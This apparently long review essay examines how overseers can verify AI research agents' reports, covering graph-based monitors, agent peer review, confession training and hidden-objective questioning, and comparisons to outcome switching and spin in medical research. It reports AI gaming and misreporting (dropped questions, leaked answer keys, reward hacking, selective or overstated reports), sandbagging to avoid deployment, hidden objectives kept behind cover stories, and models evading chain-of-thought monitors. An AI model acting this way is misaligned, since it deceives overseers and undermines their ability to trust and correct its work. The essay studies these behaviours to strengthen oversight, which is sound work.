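Suppose a director asks for a test of method 7 on every question, and the agent drops the questions that time out, then reports a gain of 2.3 points. In the raw record, hundreds of messages about other methods might separate these events. The graph is meant to put them together, so the monitor can see that the agent didn't do what the director asked.

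The graph usually helped, but the monitors still missed a lot. Averaged over the eight models in the test, the scores were as follows, where 1 is perfect:

| Subset | Locating the evidence, original material | Locating the evidence, graph | Identifying the decision, original material | Identifying the decision, graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpecGAP | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| SilentSwap | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
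| FeedbackTrace | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.47 |

In SilentSwap, the graph made monitors much better at finding the altered code but only slightly better at explaining what had changed. All eight models ran with their reasoning switched off or set low, so they might do better with more reasoning.

The main test also gave the monitors an advantage, because every SilentSwap and FeedbackTrace example contained something to find. In a separate test, half the examples contained nothing to find. On FeedbackTrace, the graph raised GLM-5.3's detection rate from 46% to 54% and cut its false alarm rate from 36% to 16%. If one stretch of work in ten contained a decision worth reporting, about 27% of GLM-5.3's warnings would be correct with the graph, compared with 12% without it. With the graph, GPT-5.6 Luna caught 94% of the cases but also raised false alarms on 84% of the examples with nothing to find,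 so its warnings would be correct hardly more often than random picks.

Long records made the task harder. For three of the models, the average rate of finding relevant evidence in the original conversations fell from 67% in the shortest third of conversations to 42% in the longest third. Using the graph raised the rate for the longest third by about 11 points, but a typical conversation there had only about 86,000 tokens, far fewer than a 12-week project would produce. FeedbackTrace also includes only decisions that a user noticed and objected to, and decisions that users overlook may be harder to find.

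Sun and colleagues then added the graph to Codex, with reminders to review the work before starting a plan and before reporting results. They ran five research tasks with and without these additions. In one, Codex had to choose the best setting for a classifier, but the plan didn't define "best". Without the additions, Codex chose a setting that raised accuracy from 70% to 80% and cut recall, the share of true cases it found, from 100% to 33%. With them, it asked the user, who also preferred accuracy. In another task, Codex traced an apparent gain to validation data that had leaked into training.

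Codex disclosed the main problem in all five tasks with the additions and in none without them. But the researchers had adapted the tasks from known failures and ran each version only once. The additions also included checklists, so the improvement may not have come from the graph.

### Review by other agents

*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) summarises a much larger experiment, *A Society of AI Scientists*, by Ahmad, Schmidgall and colleagues. For 12 weeks, 936 agents from 35 laboratories wrote papers and reviewed each other's work. People chose the topics and budgets but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. The agents kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers to output files. Other agents recalculated headline findings from those files and reproduced every claim they tested.

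The agents also reported many failures. Only 22.6% of the studies supported their main hypothesis, and other agents cited negative results as often as positive ones once both earned the same credit. Of the 62 agents in the first laboratory, 20 openly corrected something they had claimed before their papers came out.

In the final week, one laboratory started a journal. Its agents handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65, but referees who read only the text were poor at telling sound papers from flawed ones. They found the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts, but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, which disclosed the limitation. The journal's editor, also an agent, concluded that such referees "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one". If half the papers had the flaw, an objection from these referees would raise the probability that a paper was flawed only from 50%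 to 52%.

The AI review system in *Discuss More, Comment Less* (2026) forbids reviewers from listing a limitation as a weakness if the authors have already acknowledged it. This would stop repeated objections, but it might also let an agent excuse a fatal flaw by mentioning it. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) reports that some AI reviewers rated a paper lower when it disclosed that an agent had planned and run the experiments. A reporter who expects a lower rating has a reason to disclose less.

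Looking at the code was much more informative. When the referees stopped during a credit outage, the editor examined the code of three waiting submissions and found a serious problem in each within 15 minutes. One program looked up the answer key, one gave the model the functions it was supposed to discover, and one replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. After the editor's warning, another agent checked its own submission and found leaked answers. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6% and the result was no longer statistically significant, and the agent withdrew the paper.

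A guest editor also turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the papers' data. Of the 156 criticisms that the referees had called major, 77 overturned the paper's headline conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 minor ones. A principal who acted on every major criticism would be wrong about half the time, and one who ignored the minor criticisms would miss almost a quarter of those that overturned a headline conclusion.

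### What the logs can settle

Reading the report alone can reveal contradictions and missing information, but most of the questions a principal needs to check require more access.

| Question | What a checker needs |
|---|---|
| Does the report acknowledge a known limitation? | The report |
| Did this number come from the run that the report describes? | Result files with clearly named entries |
| Did the agent change the data, the test or the goal? | The original plan, the code and the record of the work |
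| Would a criticism overturn the result? | Code and data that the checker can run |
| How many attempts does the report leave out? | A log that software updates whenever a run starts |

This fits Luo and colleagues' finding that their judge model did little better than chance until it had the logs and code. FaithDetector also relies on the agent's records. To catch selective reporting, software could start from the logs and list every run that the report doesn't mention. The director would still have to decide which omissions matter.

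Logs are less helpful when the numbers are right but the agent misunderstands them. According to Maier, 552 of the agents' abstracts reported null results, and 68% of those treated a lack of statistical significance as proof of no effect. In the hypothetical project, where the standard error is 1 point, a method that truly gains 1 point would miss the usual 1.64-point threshold for significance 74% of the time. If the agents report that 17 methods "do not work", the director may abandon some that do. For a measured gain of 0.4 points, it would be better to report a 95% confidence interval of about −1.6 to 2.4 points, which shows how little the test ruled out.

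The agents once plotted thousands of errors from a service that was refusing requests and described the result as a "collapse" of self-improvement. A reviewer could trace every point on such a graph correctly to a log and still miss the mistake. To see it, the reviewer would have to ask what else could have produced the pattern and then look at the error messages.

A principal also has to judge whether a correct result is worth pursuing. Two Gemini models compared 202 of the agents' papers with similar human preprints and rated the agents' work about two points higher out of ten for experimental rigour, but slightly lower for novelty and significance. However, the models read only the text, and Maier reports that in another test all 21 text-only judge configurations failed a basic check using text with scrambled words. The agents' overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory,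 which had a structured process for replicating results.

A comparison of papers on continual learning, or teaching a model new things without making it forget old ones, found a larger difference. Of 125 agent studies, 20% introduced a new method, measure, problem or similar contribution, compared with 90% of 166 human papers. Major conferences had already accepted the human papers, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents. But most of the agent studies diagnosed a problem in a test the agents had built themselves and offered no solution. A director could confirm every number in such a study and still have no good reason to pay for a second phase.

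## Training AI models to admit faults in a separate report

Asking an agent what went wrong is easier than checking its report from the outside, which takes logs, code and time. Greenblatt found that agents often admit to incomplete work when asked, and the check-ins at Arcadia Impact relied on similar questions, but agents may not answer honestly. Several groups have therefore tried to train models to report their own faults.

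### How confessions work

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of the model GPT-5 Thinking that writes a second report, called a confession, about its own answer. The method works as follows:

1. The model answers the user's request as usual.
2. A system message, which carries instructions from the developer, asks for a confession about that answer.
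3. The model lists every instruction, constraint and goal that the answer should have met, including implicit ones. It then assesses whether the answer met each of them, and adds any uncertainties and difficult judgement calls.
4. During training, a judge model scores the confession for completeness and accuracy. This score has no effect on the reward for the answer.

In one example, a user asked for a letter with sentences that alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model labelled its sentences "(12)" and "(18)", but the labels didn't match the actual word counts. In its confession, it listed the word-count rule and marked it as broken.

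OpenAI rewards answers and confessions separately because the reward for an answer already combines correctness, style and helpfulness, among other things. If an admission lowered that reward, the model could learn to hide its shortcuts. With separate rewards, a model that cheats keeps any reward it got by cheating and gets another for admitting it. Confession training therefore makes cheating easier to see but does not discourage it. According to ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, OpenAI also used different training examples for answers and confessions, with a quarter of the total used for confessions.

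A model might still learn to fool the judge that scores its confessions. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, argue that telling the truth is usually easier. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a hard programming problem and a 50% chance of tricking the tests, so cheating earns more reward on average. A false denial might also fool the confession judge half the time. But the model can point to the code it used to cheat, and if the judge accepts such admissions more than half the time, admitting earns more reward on average than denying.

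OpenAI tested this argument with word-count tasks and a weak judge that was bad at counting. The same judge scored both answers and confessions. During training, the model got better at tricking the judge about its answers, but its rate of confessing to broken word-count rules rose to nearly 100%.

### What the 4.4% figure measures

OpenAI then tried to make the model misbehave. In one test, described in Slashdot's *OpenAI Has Trained Its LLM To Confess To Bad Behavior*, the model was told to write code that solved a problem in nanoseconds, which was impossible. It set the code's timer to zero and later confessed. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, a news article about the research, reports that in 11 of 12 tests the model confessed at least half the times it misbehaved. Slashdot reports only that the model confessed "in 11 out of 12 sets of tests", which a reader could easily mistake for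 a 92% confession rate.

OpenAI's best-known figure is a false-negative rate of 4.4%, the share of all answers in which the model misbehaved and then failed to confess, averaged across the tests. Quartz described it as how often the model fails to confess when it breaks the rules, but that rate is much higher. Particle News' *OpenAI Tests Confession Channel to Get AI Models to Admit Misbehavior* gives an average confession rate of 74.3%, so on average the model did not confess to about a quarter of its misbehaviour.

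The 4.4% figure alone reveals little about how willing a model is to confess, because it also depends on how often the model misbehaves:

| Misbehaving answers, out of 1,000 | Of these, not confessed | False negatives as a share of all answers | Confession rate when the model misbehaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 44 | 4.4% | 91% |
| 170 | 44 | 4.4% | 74% |
| 60 | 44 | 4.4% | 27% |

The model also confessed to things it had not done. Across five tests for hallucination (invented facts), it falsely confessed in 11% of answers and failed to admit a real hallucination in 2.9%. A director should therefore check the log before acting on a confession. OpenAI found that almost all the missed confessions occurred because the instructions were ambiguous or the model did not realise it had made a mistake.

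### What training changed

GPT-5 Thinking confessed fairly well even before this training. In their January 2026 follow-up, Barak and colleagues compared confessions from before and after a newer, somewhat improved round of training. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well, but when it had misbehaved, the trained model was more likely to say that the misbehaviour had made it fail a specific objective and less likely to say it was unsure.

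The exception was a test for sandbagging, or deliberately performing badly. The model learned that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%, and sometimes gave wrong answers on purpose. After training, its confessions seemed to get worse. In most of the apparent failures, the model admitted submitting wrong answers but not that it had done so to stay below the limit. A director reading such a confession would learn that the result was unreliable but might attribute it to a lack of ability.

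Developers can also look for misbehaviour in a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. Barak and colleagues gave a monitoring model the chain of thought, the confession or both. The monitor often did worse with the confession than with the chain of thought, though adding the confession to the chain of thought sometimes helped. Many of these tests measured whether a hint had influenced an answer, which confessions are not designed to report. Confessions also follow a fixed format, so they may miss problems that nobody thought to ask about.

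However, confessions still worked when the model wrote no chain of thought. This matters more now than it did in January. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's newer model is better at controlling what appears in its chain of thought and can sometimes evade monitors under adversarial conditions. Such a model might also be able to shape its confessions, and OpenAI has not shown that confession training would prevent this.

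### From simple errors to hidden objectives

None of OpenAI's tests was designed to make the model lie in the confession itself. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2026) created pressure to do so by giving models a secret objective and telling them not to reveal it.

Self-report fine-tuning starts with 385 factual questions. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 to answer each question once correctly and once incorrectly, and then to say truthfully whether its answer had been right. They then gave the model long tasks with a hidden objective and questioned it afterwards. In one task, it had to book travel for a group of visitors while secretly using only American Airlines, even though this cost far more.

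The untrained model always denied having a hidden objective. The trained model almost always admitted it, and when it had none, it falsely admitted to one at most 1% of the time. The researchers divided each objective into three details, and questioning recovered between 28% and 100% of them, depending on the task. In three of the four tasks, questioning worked just as well when they gave the model an innocent cover story to use.

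Further experiments help explain why the training worked. Most of the benefit disappeared when Li and colleagues trained the model only on the admissions and not on the wrong answers. The same happened when they used hard questions that the model consistently got wrong and trained it to label those answers false. The model apparently believed the answers, so it was learning to repeat corrections it did not believe. Training it to report what it believed restored much of the benefit.

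Questioning worked best when it began with a multiple-choice question and moved gradually to open ones. Starting with "What is your secret objective?" led to more denials. A fault report could similarly begin with "Did you complete every planned run?" before asking for an explanation.

The training did not make the model any less likely to pursue its hidden objective. When a user's request conflicted with a developer's instructions, the trained model followed the developer 61% of the time, down from 72% before training. To avoid such side effects, a developer could leave the working agent unchanged and train a separate copy to answer questions about its record. This still worked much better than questioning the untrained model, but the copy was more easily misled by cover stories.

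The hidden objectives in these experiments came from written instructions. A model might be less able or willing to describe a habit it had acquired in training. In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) studied a model that other researchers had trained to exploit invented biases in its reward and to deny doing so. They added a small set of extra weights that switch on only after the model has answered, and trained these weights to produce an honest review. The review caught 96.6% of the answers that exploited a bias. The original model caught none when it reviewed itself, and an outside model caught 46.1%. The review also wrongly flagged 4.7% of clean answers. At these rates, if one answer in ten had a hidden fault, about 70% of the review's warnings would be correct. But Dietz and colleagues trained each version only once and reported the best result from several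 ways of asking.

### Would it work on real projects?

An agent can only confess to a fault it recognises. *Spilling the Beans* and OpenAI's post acknowledge this limit. abhishuoza, a blogger who repeated the confession experiment with a small model, found that honest confessions depended heavily on the model's ability to check its own work. Mitra, in *OpenAI's Confessions Paper Has a Blind Spot. Here's What Fills It*, suggests combining confessions with probes, which look for signs of a problem in a model's internal activity.

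How much this limit matters depends on how often agents know what they have done wrong. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) gave agents 20 small coding tasks in which one test contradicted the instructions, so an agent could pass every test only by breaking the rules. Agents cheated in 467 cases, and only 142 of their reports (30%) explained the contradiction clearly. Kimi K3 explained it in 70 of 83 cases and Gemini 3.6 Flash in none of 120. Yet in one task, Gemini added a line that returned the expected answer only for the faulty test's exact input, which would be hard to do without noticing the contradiction. These were ordinary reports, and agents trained to confess in a separate report might have disclosed more of what they knew.

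Longer tasks give agents more chances to miss their own faults. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), agents took invalid shortcuts in 681 runs on machine-learning tasks. They identified the shortcut or questioned the method in writing in 59% of those runs. In most of the other runs, they discussed only whether the results would generalise. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) examined 2,518 long agent runs and found that agents rarely caught their own mistakes. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) found that models could identify a trick as cheating but made excuses for it when judging their own actions.

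Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, has questioned whether OpenAI's training made its model more honest. The model already confessed fairly well, and the tests may have given it little reason to lie. He thinks the training probably made its confessions more thorough rather than more honest, which is still useful. His own group tried giving a model a special channel for honest answers, but this worked no better than training the model to be honest in general.

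OpenAI's researchers agreed with part of this. Gabriel Wu reported that they had found no deliberate omissions even before the confession training. But he pointed to the word-count experiment, where the model learned to cheat and still became better at confessing. Marks replied that confessions might have stayed just as good without the training. OpenAI had not run that comparison. Wu also argued that, for most purposes, trying harder to find the truth is nearly the same as being more honest.

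Another critic worried that a model could benefit from leaving subtle cheating out of its confession. Suppose the judge has a 0.1% chance of noticing the cheating, but a 5% chance of misunderstanding an honest explanation of it and marking it as wrong. The model then does better to confess only to a few minor faults, unless the penalty for omitting the serious one is more than 50 times the penalty for a misunderstood confession. OpenAI's researchers replied that they were exploring heavy penalties for such omissions and ways to give the judge more computing power than the model it judges.

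These disagreements are hard to settle without tests on real work, and no one appears to have published a test of confessions on research projects that last days or weeks. In December 2025, Particle News described the method as a research tool that OpenAI had not deployed in ChatGPT, and OpenAI does not seem to have announced any deployment since.

### Fault reports in a quarterly review

In the hypothetical project, the director could ask for a separate fault report. It would list what the agents were supposed to do, where they fell short and which judgement calls they made. The judgement calls may be the most useful part, because a log can record that an agent dropped 30 test questions without recording that the agent was unsure whether it should.

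An agent that writes a single fault report in week 12 may have little information about what other agents did in week 2. A better design would have software request a short report from each agent as it finishes a task and save the report with the log. The director could then read a list of the admitted faults and have someone check the most serious ones.

The company should also keep these reports out of the scores it uses to train or rank its agents. As the ML Safety Newsletter points out, a developer that uses confessions to train away bad behaviour may favour models that misbehave and hide it.

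A fault report that lists no faults is only weak evidence that the work is sound. Suppose 40 of the 400 runs have a fault, and agents admit 74% of them, as in OpenAI's tests. About ten of the runs with clean reports, or roughly 3%, would still be faulty. Real projects could be worse, because faults often have a common cause. If the scoring code has a bug that no agent has noticed, all 400 runs could be wrong even though every agent honestly reported no faults. To find the bug, someone would have to examine the code or rescore the results with a program the agents did not write.

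## Omitted results and favourable wording in human research

A fault report contains only the faults the agent noticed and disclosed. In medicine and psychology, readers sometimes have a better check because they can compare the published article with a plan the researchers recorded before they had any results.

### Outcomes that change between plan and publication

Before a clinical trial starts, the researchers choose a primary outcome, the main measure of whether the treatment works, and usually several secondary outcomes. Many countries require them to list these outcomes in a public register. Outcome switching means dropping a planned outcome, adding a new one, or swapping a primary outcome with a secondary one, without telling the reader. Suppose a cancer drug has no effect on survival, the primary outcome, but patients report slightly less fatigue. If the article presents fatigue as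 the primary outcome, readers may conclude that the trial succeeded when it failed.

*COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in 2015. For each trial, a researcher found the plan in force before the trial began and searched the article for every outcome the plan listed. A second researcher checked this work, and a senior colleague then repeated it. The team counted a switched outcome as correctly reported if the article declared the change, as the reporting standard CONSORT requires.

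Fifty-eight of the trials (87%) had discrepancies. The articles correctly reported 76% of the 97 planned primary outcomes and 55% of the 818 secondary ones. They also included 365 new outcomes without identifying them as new, an average of 5.4 per trial. The team sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials.

| Journal | Trials | Primary outcomes correctly reported | Secondary outcomes correctly reported | Letters published (online or in print) |
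|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 44% | 31% | 5 of 5 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 25% | 72% | 2 of 2 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 82% | 70% | 0 of 11 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 71% | 65% | 16 of 20 |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 96% | 47% | 0 of 20 |

These counts don't show how often switching made a treatment look better. Goldacre and colleagues cite an earlier review in which switching favoured statistically significant results in about half the trials where researchers could assess this.

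Editors at the *New England Journal of Medicine* replied that interested readers could compare the plan with the article themselves. But each comparison took the team between one and seven hours. A director who has one hour to review a whole project needs the report to list the planned measures next to the reported ones.

### Accepting a study before the results exist

Registered reports remove some of the incentive to hide a failure. Researchers send a journal their hypothesis and methods before they collect data. If the reviewers approve, the journal promises to publish the study whatever the results, as long as the researchers follow the plan.

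*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 randomly chosen ordinary articles. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary articles and 44% of the registered reports.

A rate of 96% is hard to explain without some selection. Scheel points out in the conference abstract *Positive result rates in psychology* that psychology studies tend to have low statistical power, so they often miss real effects. Suppose 80% of hypotheses are true, a study detects a true effect 80% of the time, and 5% of studies of false hypotheses give a positive result by chance. About 65% of studies should support their hypothesis. To raise that share to 96% by withholding negative results alone, researchers and journals would have to withhold about 92% of them. They would need to withhold fewer if researchers also changed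 their hypotheses or analyses after seeing the data.

But selective reporting may not account for the whole gap of 52 percentage points. Researchers chose their own format, and those who choose registered reports may be testing riskier ideas or repeating earlier studies that they doubt. *Preregistration in practice* describes two other comparisons, in which preregistered studies, those with a plan on record in advance, supported their hypotheses less often than other studies (64% against 79% in one, and 48% against 66% in the other). These gaps are much smaller, perhaps because many preregistered studies had no promise of publication. The rate of positive results in ordinary articles ranges from 66% to 96% across the comparisons, so the choice of articles and the definition of a positive result must matter too.

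Poor research is a less likely explanation. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers rated registered reports as much more rigorous than ordinary articles on similar topics, and about equally novel.

A director can approve the deciding test in advance and promise that a clear negative result won't count against the team, but can't promise to fund a second phase regardless of what the first one finds.

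### How wording affects expert readers

Researchers can also report the planned outcome but describe it too favourably, which medical researchers call spin. *Spin in the Titles and Abstracts* (Hamdan, Niewchas and colleagues, 2025) found spin in 35 of 66 abstracts of allergy and immunology trials whose primary result was not statistically significant.

*Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results* (Boutron et al., 2014) reports a randomised trial, called SPIIN, that measured how spin affects readers. The researchers took abstracts that described a cancer treatment favourably although the trial's primary result was not significant, and wrote a neutral version of each. They then randomly assigned 300 clinicians with research experience to read an abstract with spin or one without.

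*Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reproduces one pair of abstracts, from a breast cancer trial. The original concludes that treatment A was "at least as effective" as the alternative, with results "slightly favoring" it. The neutral version concludes that treatment A was "not more effective" and adds the death rates, which the original left out. SPIIN therefore tested the combined effect of wording and omission.

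The ASCO Post's *Abstract 'Spin' Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome* gives the average ratings, on a scale from 0 to 10:

| Question | With spin | Without spin | Difference | P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would the treatment benefit patients? | 3.6 | 2.9 | +0.71 | 0.030 |
| How rigorous was the study? | 4.5 | 5.1 | −0.59 | 0.034 |
| Do you want to read the full article? | 5.1 | 4.3 | +0.77 | 0.029 |
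| How important is the study? | 4.6 | 4.9 | −0.38 | 0.18 |
| Would another trial be interesting? | 4.8 | 4.2 | +0.64 | 0.061 |

SPIIN's primary outcome was the first question, on perceived benefit. The effect was modest and uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.07 to 1.35 points. Clinicians who read spin rated the study's methods lower but the treatment higher, so some scepticism about a report may not be enough to cancel its influence. The last two differences were not statistically significant, but the difference in interest in another trial was almost as large as the effect on perceived benefit, so SPIIN can't rule out an effect there.

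A later trial suggests that readers do better when they can see the main result. *Physician characteristics associated with proper assessment of overstated conclusions in research abstracts* (Tsujimoto, Aoki and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment with 567 primary care physicians in Japan. Even the abstracts with overstated conclusions reported the primary outcome properly. The researchers concluded that physicians then judged the abstracts soundly whether or not the conclusion was overstated.

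Of the 286 physicians who read an overstated conclusion, 44% rated its validity at five or more out of ten. Physicians who had led clinical research were better at spotting overstatement but also more likely to give accurate conclusions a low rating. A director with a research background may therefore be too harsh on an honest report.

### When a language model writes the summary

A director may read a language model's summary instead of the researchers' own words. Yun and colleagues gave the SPIIN abstracts and questions to 22 models from 2024 or earlier. Spin raised every model's rating of the treatment more than it had raised the clinicians', and it carried over into the models' plain-language summaries. When asked, Claude 3.5 Sonnet identified whether an abstract contained spin 97% of the time, but spin still raised its ratings.

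A model can also exaggerate a carefully worded article. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. They looked for three kinds of change:

- The summary drops a limit on who or what the result covers.
- The summary moves a finding from the past tense to the present, so "reduced" becomes "reduces".
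- The summary turns a description of a result into a recommendation.

In one case, researchers found that a diabetes drug controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in a specific group of young people. LLaMA 3.3 described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with the disease.

Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a broad conclusion of this kind. The table shows how much higher the share was in the models' summaries, in percentage points:

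| Model | Simple request for a summary | Request that also said to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | +69 | +73 |
| ChatGPT-4o | +45 | +60 |
| DeepSeek | +26 | +67 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +11 | +4 |

Asking for accuracy made most of these models worse. Peters and Chin-Yee also compared several models' summaries of full articles with experts' summaries written for a medical newsletter. They describe the models as "nearly five times more likely" to generalise broadly, but the figure is an odds ratio of 4.85, not a ratio of probabilities. If 50% of the experts' summaries contained a broad conclusion, this odds ratio would mean 83% of the models' did. Some of these conclusions may also have been justified, since the study only checked whether they went beyond the original text.

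Newer AI systems still overstate their evidence. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) studied reports that combine many sources. A language model scored each main claim from 1 (matches the evidence) to 5, and the researchers considered a score of 3 or more materially misleading. On one set of research questions, 27% of claims by GPT-5.6 Sol, 52% by Claude Opus 5.5 and 93% by Gemini Deep Research scored 3 or more. The true rates may be lower, because a human annotator agreed with only 62% of these verdicts.

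GPT-5.6 Luna opened only 19% of the documents it cited, and Claude Sonnet 5 opened only 2%. When the researchers supplied the full documents and told the agents to match their claims to the evidence, the share of misleading claims fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet. Either change alone helped much less. An agent that summarises a project for the board should therefore have the underlying results as well as the previous summary.

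Models can also make research sound less valuable than it is. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) asked models whether anyone had already studied 40 questions from newly accepted papers. When GPT-6 Astra had to answer yes or no, it correctly judged 98% of the questions unstudied, but it said so plainly in only 8% of its ordinary answers. It usually hedged by saying that related work had already covered most of the question. The share of clear answers rose to 95% when Zyskind used a fixed template that began with the model's yes-or-no judgement and then added its separate checks of the cited papers. This is another reason for a project report to answer fixed questions directly, starting with whether the main measure met its target.

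### Accounting for every participant

Medical researchers use a simple flow diagram to show what happened to missing data. *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out the current version of CONSORT, includes this diagram and a 30-item checklist. The diagram shows how many participants remained at each stage of a trial and why the others dropped out.

The Japanese experiment is a good example of how to report exclusions. The researchers invited 7,040 physicians and randomly assigned 622 to the two groups. They excluded 14 who spent less than 30 seconds on the page and 41 who did not finish the survey, which left 567. A reader can check the subtraction and ask whether the exclusions were reasonable.

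The same kind of diagram can account for runs. In the hypothetical project, it might start with 400 runs. If 30 crashed, and the agents stopped 50 early and excluded another 30 for a wrong setting, the results should rest on 290 runs. A different total would mean that some runs were unaccounted for. The starting figure should come from the log, because a diagram that left out a whole batch of runs could still add up.

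A complete diagram doesn't prevent outcome switching, since the agents could account for all 400 runs and still report only the most favourable measure. CONSORT therefore also asks researchers to explain important changes made after the trial began, including any unplanned outcomes or analyses. These requirements have little effect unless journals enforce them. All five journals that Goldacre and colleagues checked were listed by CONSORT as endorsing it, but the *New England Journal of Medicine* denied that it required authors to comply.

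### Looking at the results early

Researchers sometimes need to check a trial before it ends, for example in case the treatment is harming patients. They often give this job to a data monitoring committee, a small group of experts who are independent of the trial's sponsor. The committee sees interim results at set times and advises whether the trial should continue.

*Perioperative systemic therapy and cytoreductive surgery with HIPEC versus upfront cytoreductive surgery*, the protocol for a trial of bowel cancer treatment, schedules reviews after 80, 160 and 240 patients. The trial stops after the first review if fewer than half the patients in the experimental group have had the complete operation, or if serious complications are at least 20% more common in that group. The reviewing committee only gives advice, but the trial's leaders must tell an ethics committee if they reject it.

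The rules need to be fixed in advance because each extra look at the data raises the chance of a false positive. Suppose the agents test a useless method on a growing set of questions, and they stop and report an effect if the measured difference, in either direction, exceeds 1.96 standard errors when they look. If they look only at the end, they have a 5% chance of a false positive. If they also look halfway, the chance rises to about 8.3%. This is less than the 9.75% for two independent looks because both looks include the first half of the data.

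| Equally spaced looks | Chance of a false positive at 1.96 standard errors | Maximum chance at 3 standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 8% | 0.5% |
| 3 | 11% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 14% | 1.4% |
| 10 | 19% | 2.7% |
| 20 | 25% | 5.4% |

If the agents could keep adding data and rechecking the result indefinitely, they would eventually cross the 1.96 threshold even with a useless method. Choosing the best of many methods is a separate problem, and an agent that does both is even more likely to get a false success.

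A stricter threshold for stopping early solves most of the problem. *The REstart or STop Antithrombotics Randomised Trial (RESTART) after stroke* suggests a difference of at least three standard errors as grounds for stopping. With that threshold, the exact number of looks matters little, so the protocol doesn't fix one. *Effect of high-dose intravenous vitamin C on organ support-free days*, the protocol for a trial in severe pancreatitis, plans a single look at the halfway point and uses O'Brien–Fleming boundaries, which are strictest at the start. In their classic form, with one halfway look, these boundaries require a difference of about 2.8 standard errors at that look and about 1.98 at the final test. Independent statisticians do the interim analysis, and the investigators don't see the results until the trial ends.

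Looking at interim results is harmless if it can't change the test or when the test ends. Daily checks for broken code are therefore safe, and stopping a project because it is failing doesn't create false successes. The director needs the stricter threshold only when a good interim result could end the test early.

### When the plan has to change

Exploratory research can't follow a fixed plan, because each result affects what is worth trying next. Editors at *Annals of Internal Medicine* made a similar objection to COMPare, writing that pre-specification is "not an altar at which to worship". But Goldacre and colleagues had accepted any change declared in the article. They also added two outcomes to their own plan and identified them as additions.

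FORRT, a group that promotes open research methods, advises researchers to list every departure from their plan and show how it affected the results. Many registration platforms make this practical by letting researchers upload dated amendments while keeping the earlier versions.

For an AI project, each amendment should also record which results the agents had already seen. Suppose the agents have tested six methods by week 5, when they replace the main test because many of its answer keys are wrong. The director needs to know whether the method they favour was losing on the old test. The agents could also rerun all six methods on the new one. Software should date each amendment and keep the old version of the plan, so that an agent can't rewrite the plan to match its results.

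The reporting safeguards from medical research suit different stages of such a project. A flow diagram works throughout, since it shows counts of what happened, planned or not. Registered reports and strict limits on early looks at the data are too rigid for the search for a method, but they fit the final test of the winning one. Before that test, the agents can commit to the method, the measure, the number of questions and the threshold for success, and the director can approve these choices before anyone sees a result.

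## How bad news is lost in projects and boardrooms

Readers of a clinical trial can often look up the plan and see what the article left out, but a company executive usually has to rely on what the project manager writes about how a project is going. Much of the research on these internal reports concerns software projects, where executives may not learn of serious trouble until it is too late to save much of the money.

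### Status reports on software projects

Snow, Keil and Wallace (2007), in *The effects of optimistic and pessimistic biasing on software project status reporting*, studied how managers distort reports in both directions. An optimistic report may hide a delay or a fault, while a pessimistic one exaggerates difficulties, perhaps to win a larger budget or a later deadline. An executive can't correct for this by discounting every report equally. Suppose three projects are each 60% complete, and their managers report 80%, 60% and 40%. The average is right, but an executive who cancels the project that seems furthest behind will cancel the one with the most pessimistic manager.

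Anandasivam and Premm describe a survey of 91 professionals who had worked on new computer systems in government agencies. These professionals were more likely to bias their reports on large, important projects with few controls. The reports that matter most to a principal may therefore also be the most misleading.

*The Linkage Between Reporting Quality and Performance in Information Systems Projects* (Iacovou, Smith and Thompson, 2005) describes separate surveys of people who send status reports and people who receive them. In both surveys, better reporting went with better task results and psychological outcomes. The receivers also linked it to benefits for the organisation. But this doesn't show that good reporting makes projects succeed, since a manager whose project is going well has little bad news to hide.

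In later work, the same researchers studied how project managers report selectively to the executives above them. The executive's power, the manager's trust in the executive and the quality of the executive's communication all directly affected how selectively the manager reported. An executive can therefore influence the quality of a report before reading it. Surveys probably miss some of the distortion, because a manager who misleads an executive may not admit it to a researcher, and the executive can't describe an omission they didn't notice.

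### The mum effect

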